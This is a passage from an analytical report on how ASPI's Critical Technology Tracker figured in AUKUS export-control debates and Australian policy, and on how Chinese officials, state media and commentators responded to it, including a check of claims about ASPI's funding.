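Congress settled on a conditional exemption in a defence bill that became law in December 2023. The administration first had to determine that the two allies' export controls were comparable to American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee returned to the subject in February 2024, and again nobody cited the tracker in the spoken session. In the transcript, *AUKUS Implementation and Challenges to International Security and Arms Control* (2024), members name Taiwan, New Zealand and India as possible partners in Pillar II, but they do not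 use ASPI's data on how much research other countries could add. Brad Sherman, for example, argued that joining could help Taiwan with cyber defence and information sharing.

Defense Daily reported that the State Department made the determination in August 2024 and prepared to change the rules. A year later Corben, a researcher at the United States Studies Centre, said the change had sped up some exports that used to need licences. But it contained "an exemption from the exemption", which Corben said covered many of the technologies most relevant to Pillar II (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025)).

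Even a complete ITAR exemption would have had limits. Lewis had told the committee that ITAR covered only commercial sales, while about 90 percent of American defence trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales. The exemption could still help new firms and joint projects, which may depend on commercial exports. A combined share of research papers leaves out these differences in how defence trade is conducted.

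### Australian policy

In Canberra, influence has clearly run from the government to the tracker. ASPI started from the government's list of critical technologies and uses the government's definition of them, which covers technologies that could greatly strengthen or threaten the national interest. When the tracker and a government strategy emphasise the same fields, it is probably because they started from the same list. The government helped pay for the 2024 update, which suggests that officials thought the data worth having, but not that the data changed a decision.

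The prospect of a US exemption is a better-documented cause than the tracker for the Australian laws closest to the aims of ASPI's AUKUS brief. In February 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the House committee that Australia had two relevant bills in progress. American officials were examining them to decide whether Australia qualified for the exemption. Australia therefore had a strong reason to pass the bills regardless of the tracker's findings about China's research.

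ASPI also used The Strategist to call for changes to Australian tax and investment policy to train researchers and bring their work to market, and for research grants shared between like-minded countries. In 2026 it argued that Australia should join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme. These think-tank proposals are not evidence that ministers acted on the tracker.

The tracker is, however, more relevant to Horizon Europe than to ITAR, because Horizon Europe funds joint research and membership might increase Australia's output of highly cited papers. But a ranking of countries doesn't show how large that increase would be, or whether spending the same money at home would achieve more.

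The National AI Plan is even weaker evidence that the tracker influenced policy. The government published it in December 2025, one day after ASPI updated the tracker, so ministers could not have built the plan around that update. They might have used earlier editions, but the dates don't show that they did.

Peter Varghese, a former head of Australia's foreign affairs department, reviewed public funding for strategic policy research and recommended that the government stop paying for ASPI's Washington office. The government agreed in December 2024. The decision was a setback for ASPI's standing in Canberra, but it was not a judgment on the tracker's method.

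## How Chinese officials, state media and commentators responded

ASPI lost American money when the United States froze aid, a few months after the Australian government agreed to stop paying for the institute's Washington office. Someone at ASPI wrote about the loss on social media, and Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded at a press briefing on March 11, 2025. CGTN's *China calls for resisting disinformation campaigns by anti-China institute* (2025), a state news agency report on the Chinese broadcaster's site, reports that Mao called ASPI a "so-called research institute" that serves the American agencies and arms dealers who fund it. "There is no credibility to speak of," Mao said, and called on Australians to denounce the institute.

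The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN attributes the post to the head of ASPI, while *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, attributes it to an analyst. Neither report quotes the post, so the complaint about a shortage of "anti-China materials" may be their own wording. In both accounts, Mao attacks the institute, its funding and its research in general, but doesn't mention the tracker.

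Mao had answered a question about the tracker itself two years earlier, the day after ASPI launched it. An NBC reporter said that ASPI had found China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies and that the US State Department had funded the study, then asked whether Mao agreed. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2023* (2023), Mao replied that China's achievements in science and technology "are for all to see" and contribute to progress everywhere. She then criticised countries that cut supply chains, treat science as an ideological weapon and form exclusive groups.

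Mao neither confirmed nor disputed the ranking and did not criticise ASPI, although the question had mentioned its American funding. Mao treated the ranking as praise and objected to what other governments might do with it. The ministry promotes China's scientific success, so it would have gained little by arguing that ASPI had placed China too high.

### State media and "killing with praise"

State newspapers were less restrained. On the day of Mao's answer, China Daily published *Australian think tank biased on China's technology progress*, an opinion article by one of its writers, Zhang Xi (2023). Zhang Xi called China's advances "certainly praiseworthy" but accused ASPI of using them to spread the theory of a "China threat". Zhang Xi repeated ASPI's figures without disputing any of them, but objected that ASPI presented them as a warning and urged other governments to work together to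 catch up.

In September 2024 the Chinese edition of Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, published a more serious critique by an outside contributor, Chen Jing (陈经, 2024). In *警惕西方智库“捧杀”中国科技能力* ("Beware of Western think tanks 'killing with praise' China's technological strength"), Chen argues that ASPI's finding that China leads in 57 of 64 technologies is too flattering to be true. *Pengsha*, translated here as "killing with praise", means praising someone so much that the praise does harm.

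Chen begins with the Nature Index, which ranks countries by their papers in selected leading science journals. China passed the United States in the index's 2022 figures and stayed ahead after it added 60 journals in medicine, a field where Americans are strong. But Chen describes the two countries as roughly level, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead in nearly 90 percent of technologies.

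Part of the difference comes from counting first places, since a country that is only slightly ahead in total can still come first in most fields. That can't explain all of it, because 43 of China's 57 leads were at least twofold. The rest probably comes from coverage, as the Nature Index covers the natural and health sciences, while many of ASPI's technologies belong to engineering. Chen's comparison also supports ASPI in one respect, because both rankings put China first.

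Chen suspects that ASPI picked fields in which China does well. The 30 technologies that ASPI added later don't support this. China's success rate was slightly lower among them than among the original 44, which came largely from an Australian government list.

A list of strategic technologies could still favour China without anyone intending it to. Wang Yanbo, who studies science policy at the University of Hong Kong, told the journal *Nature* that China is more likely to lead in emerging fields because it concentrates its efforts there, according to a summary by Chuang (莊) for the Taiwanese news site Anue. Wang said other countries lead in traditional fields such as semiconductors. They do lead in making chips, but ASPI ranks China first in research on advanced chip design and fabrication. Still, if Beijing steers its scientists towards the technologies that governments consider critical,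 China will look stronger on a list of those technologies than in a survey of all science.

Chen's best argument concerns what Chen calls follow-on research, in which Chinese teams move quickly into fields that scientists elsewhere have opened, helped by lower costs and a large home market. Chen considers this valuable because it keeps China close to the frontier and lets its manufacturers turn the results into products. But it produces many good papers and fewer original breakthroughs, and ASPI's method counts a paper in the top 10 percent the same whether it founded a field or refined one. The AI figures in Atkinson's Senate testimony fit this account, since China's advantage disappears when the measure narrows to highly cited papers in the top 100 journals.

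The other measures on which Chen puts the United States well ahead are less useful. Nobel prizes often reward work that is decades old, so they are a poor measure of research published between 2019 and 2023. The market value of technology companies depends on much besides science. Chen also recommends market share and dependence on foreign suppliers, which are better measures. They are close to those that the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission later used to judge China's industrial plans.

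Critics with no reason to defend Beijing have also distinguished research from technological strength. Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said of ASPI's AUKUS brief that research output "is not at all the same as innovation" (CSET's *Is China Gaining a Lead in the Tech Arms Race*). Marina Zhang had made the same point in Sydney two months before the brief came out.

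Chen goes further, saying the flattery is meant to help funders alarm Western publics and to give Western governments excuses for sanctions and for cutting economic ties with China. For evidence, Chen draws an analogy with American arms makers, saying they exaggerate China's military strength to win bigger budgets. Even if that is true of arms makers, it doesn't show how ASPI chose its fields or counted papers.

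### The commentary of December 2025

When ASPI raised China's total to 66 of 74 technologies in December 2025, the Hong Kong-based news site Asia Times reported the reaction under the headline *China cries foul after topping ASPI tech rankings*. The article quotes Zhang Jingjuan, a columnist on the nationalist site Guancha.cn, and a commentator from Zhejiang province who writes as "Copper Pea", but no Chinese official. A third commentator it quotes, from Jiangsu, was discussing a different ASPI report, on defence cooperation between Japan and Australia.

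Zhang Jingjuan and Copper Pea make overlapping cases. Their combined argument is that ASPI exaggerates China's lead, the exaggeration makes people afraid of a Chinese monopoly, and this fear helps to justify AUKUS and higher defence spending.

The columnist Zhang Jingjuan accuses ASPI of "hyping" China's lead, but the passages that Asia Times quotes offer no evidence for this and no competing figure for any technology. Zhang also says that ASPI concentrates on technologies with military uses, such as radar, satellite navigation and drones. The tracker includes these, but it also covers vaccines, electric batteries and nuclear medicine. The charge of exaggeration applies more to some of the ways people have used ASPI's count than to the count itself.

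The second step has more support. In March 2026 ASPI announced that China was "moving towards monopoly" in a growing number of technologies. The Strategist introduced the results with references to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and warned of economic dominance for China and technological dependence for everyone else. ASPI plainly wants its readers to be worried. But an accurate ranking could worry them just as much, so the alarm isn't evidence of exaggeration. Copper Pea also doesn't show that the tracker misled the Australian government.

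On the third step, Zhang Jingjuan is right that ASPI uses the ranking to argue for closer ties among US allies. ASPI says its 2023 report made 23 recommendations under four themes. They call on partners and allies to invest in research and train talent, build international partnerships, strengthen intelligence work, and consider long-term "moonshots" paid for through sovereign wealth funds. In its brief on AUKUS, ASPI also asks for closer cooperation within that partnership.

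The link to defence spending is weaker. Most of the money for the four themes would go to laboratories, universities and new companies, although intelligence agencies would benefit too. A government could follow much of the advice without buying weapons, but arms makers might gain indirectly if AUKUS projects grew.

ASPI could have every motive the commentators describe and still have counted the papers correctly. Its motives are a reason to check the work, especially because it keeps its search terms secret. Chen at least tried to check it by comparing the tracker with another ranking, while Copper Pea relied on a claim about who funds ASPI.

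### Who pays for ASPI

Copper Pea says that "about 57%" of ASPI's funding comes from defence contractors, and names Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and BAE Systems. But ASPI's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2025) lists A$443,164 from defence industries out of total revenue of A$12.18 million, or 3.6 percent. Even if all the revenue ASPI lists under "private sector" also came from defence contractors, their share would be below 10 percent.

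Most of ASPI's money came from governments. The Australian Department of Defence provided A$4 million in core funding, or 33 percent of revenue. Federal agencies added 29 percent and overseas governments 14 percent.

The 2019–20 accounts don't support the claim either. ASPI (2021) reported that the Department of Defence provided 35 percent of revenue that year, federal agencies 32 percent, and Australian states and territories 1 percent, which left at most 32 percent for all other sources together. Copper Pea may have confused the defence department with defence contractors, but the department's core payment wasn't 57 percent of revenue in either year.

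The funding note on the website of Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues' *Critical Technology Tracker* lists no arms maker as a backer. The State Department's money came from its Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda. In the note, ASPI also thanks the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian defence department's research arm, for material that helped ASPI design its searches.

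American government money is a better basis for criticism than contractors' money. Zhao cites a Wall Street Journal report that US grants made up only 10 to 12 percent of ASPI's funding since 2019 but paid for about 70 percent of its research on China. A funder with that share can strongly influence which questions researchers study, even if it never asks for a particular answer. Mao's list of funders was therefore partly right, although it left out ASPI's largest, the Australian government.

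ASPI kept updating the tracker after the freeze on American aid, publishing new editions in December 2025 and March 2026. The March edition contained its strongest warning yet about monopoly. This is some evidence against the idea that ASPI was producing alarming results to please Washington, but it isn't conclusive, because ASPI had settled the method and most of the technologies while it was still receiving American money.

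In reply to the general charge, ASPI says that its funders don't decide what it publishes. Its 2019–20 funding statement says that it "remains independent" in its research and editorial judgements and that reviewers inside and outside the institute check its work. In its opening statement at its first appearance before Senate Estimates, where Australian senators question public bodies about their spending, ASPI said that it has no institutional views and that authors write in their own names. It called itself one of the only think tanks to publish an annual report disclosing all its funding sources, and said it reports under Australia's foreign influence scheme where appropriate. The version of the statement in The Strategist also describes ASPI's funding model as "diversified".

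ASPI's disclosure of its funders is a good answer to Copper Pea, since anyone can look up the 3.6 percent, but a weaker answer to the Wall Street Journal's figure. A list of funders shows where the money came from, but not which projects ASPI would have dropped without it.

### The ranking as good news

Chinese state media have also used the tracker as evidence of success. On November 29, 2026, the state broadcaster China Media Group reported a talk by James Kynge, a senior research fellow at the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. Kynge said that China had overtaken the United States as the world's leading technological power and cited ASPI's ranking as part of the evidence. The Yangtse Evening Post, a Jiangsu newspaper, carried the report and put China's lead in 66 of 74 fields in bold type (*视频｜英学者：中国已在多个科技领域建立领先优势* (2026), "British scholar: China has established a lead in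 multiple technology fields"). Qianlong, a Beijing news portal, ran it the same evening.

Kynge called the 66 leads ASPI's latest finding, but ASPI had raised the number to 69 eight months earlier. Kynge did say that the fields were areas of research and that the judgement about China was a generalisation that would not hold for every technology. Kynge also noted that China produced 77,000 doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2024, compared with 40,000 in the United States, and credited China's communications networks with speeding up industrial automation.

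These points broaden Kynge's case beyond the headline count, but he still infers technological power from research papers, which Chen had warned against in Global Times. The broadcaster relayed this inference without objection. It also let Kynge introduce ASPI simply as an Australian think tank, twenty months after Mao had said the institute had no credibility.
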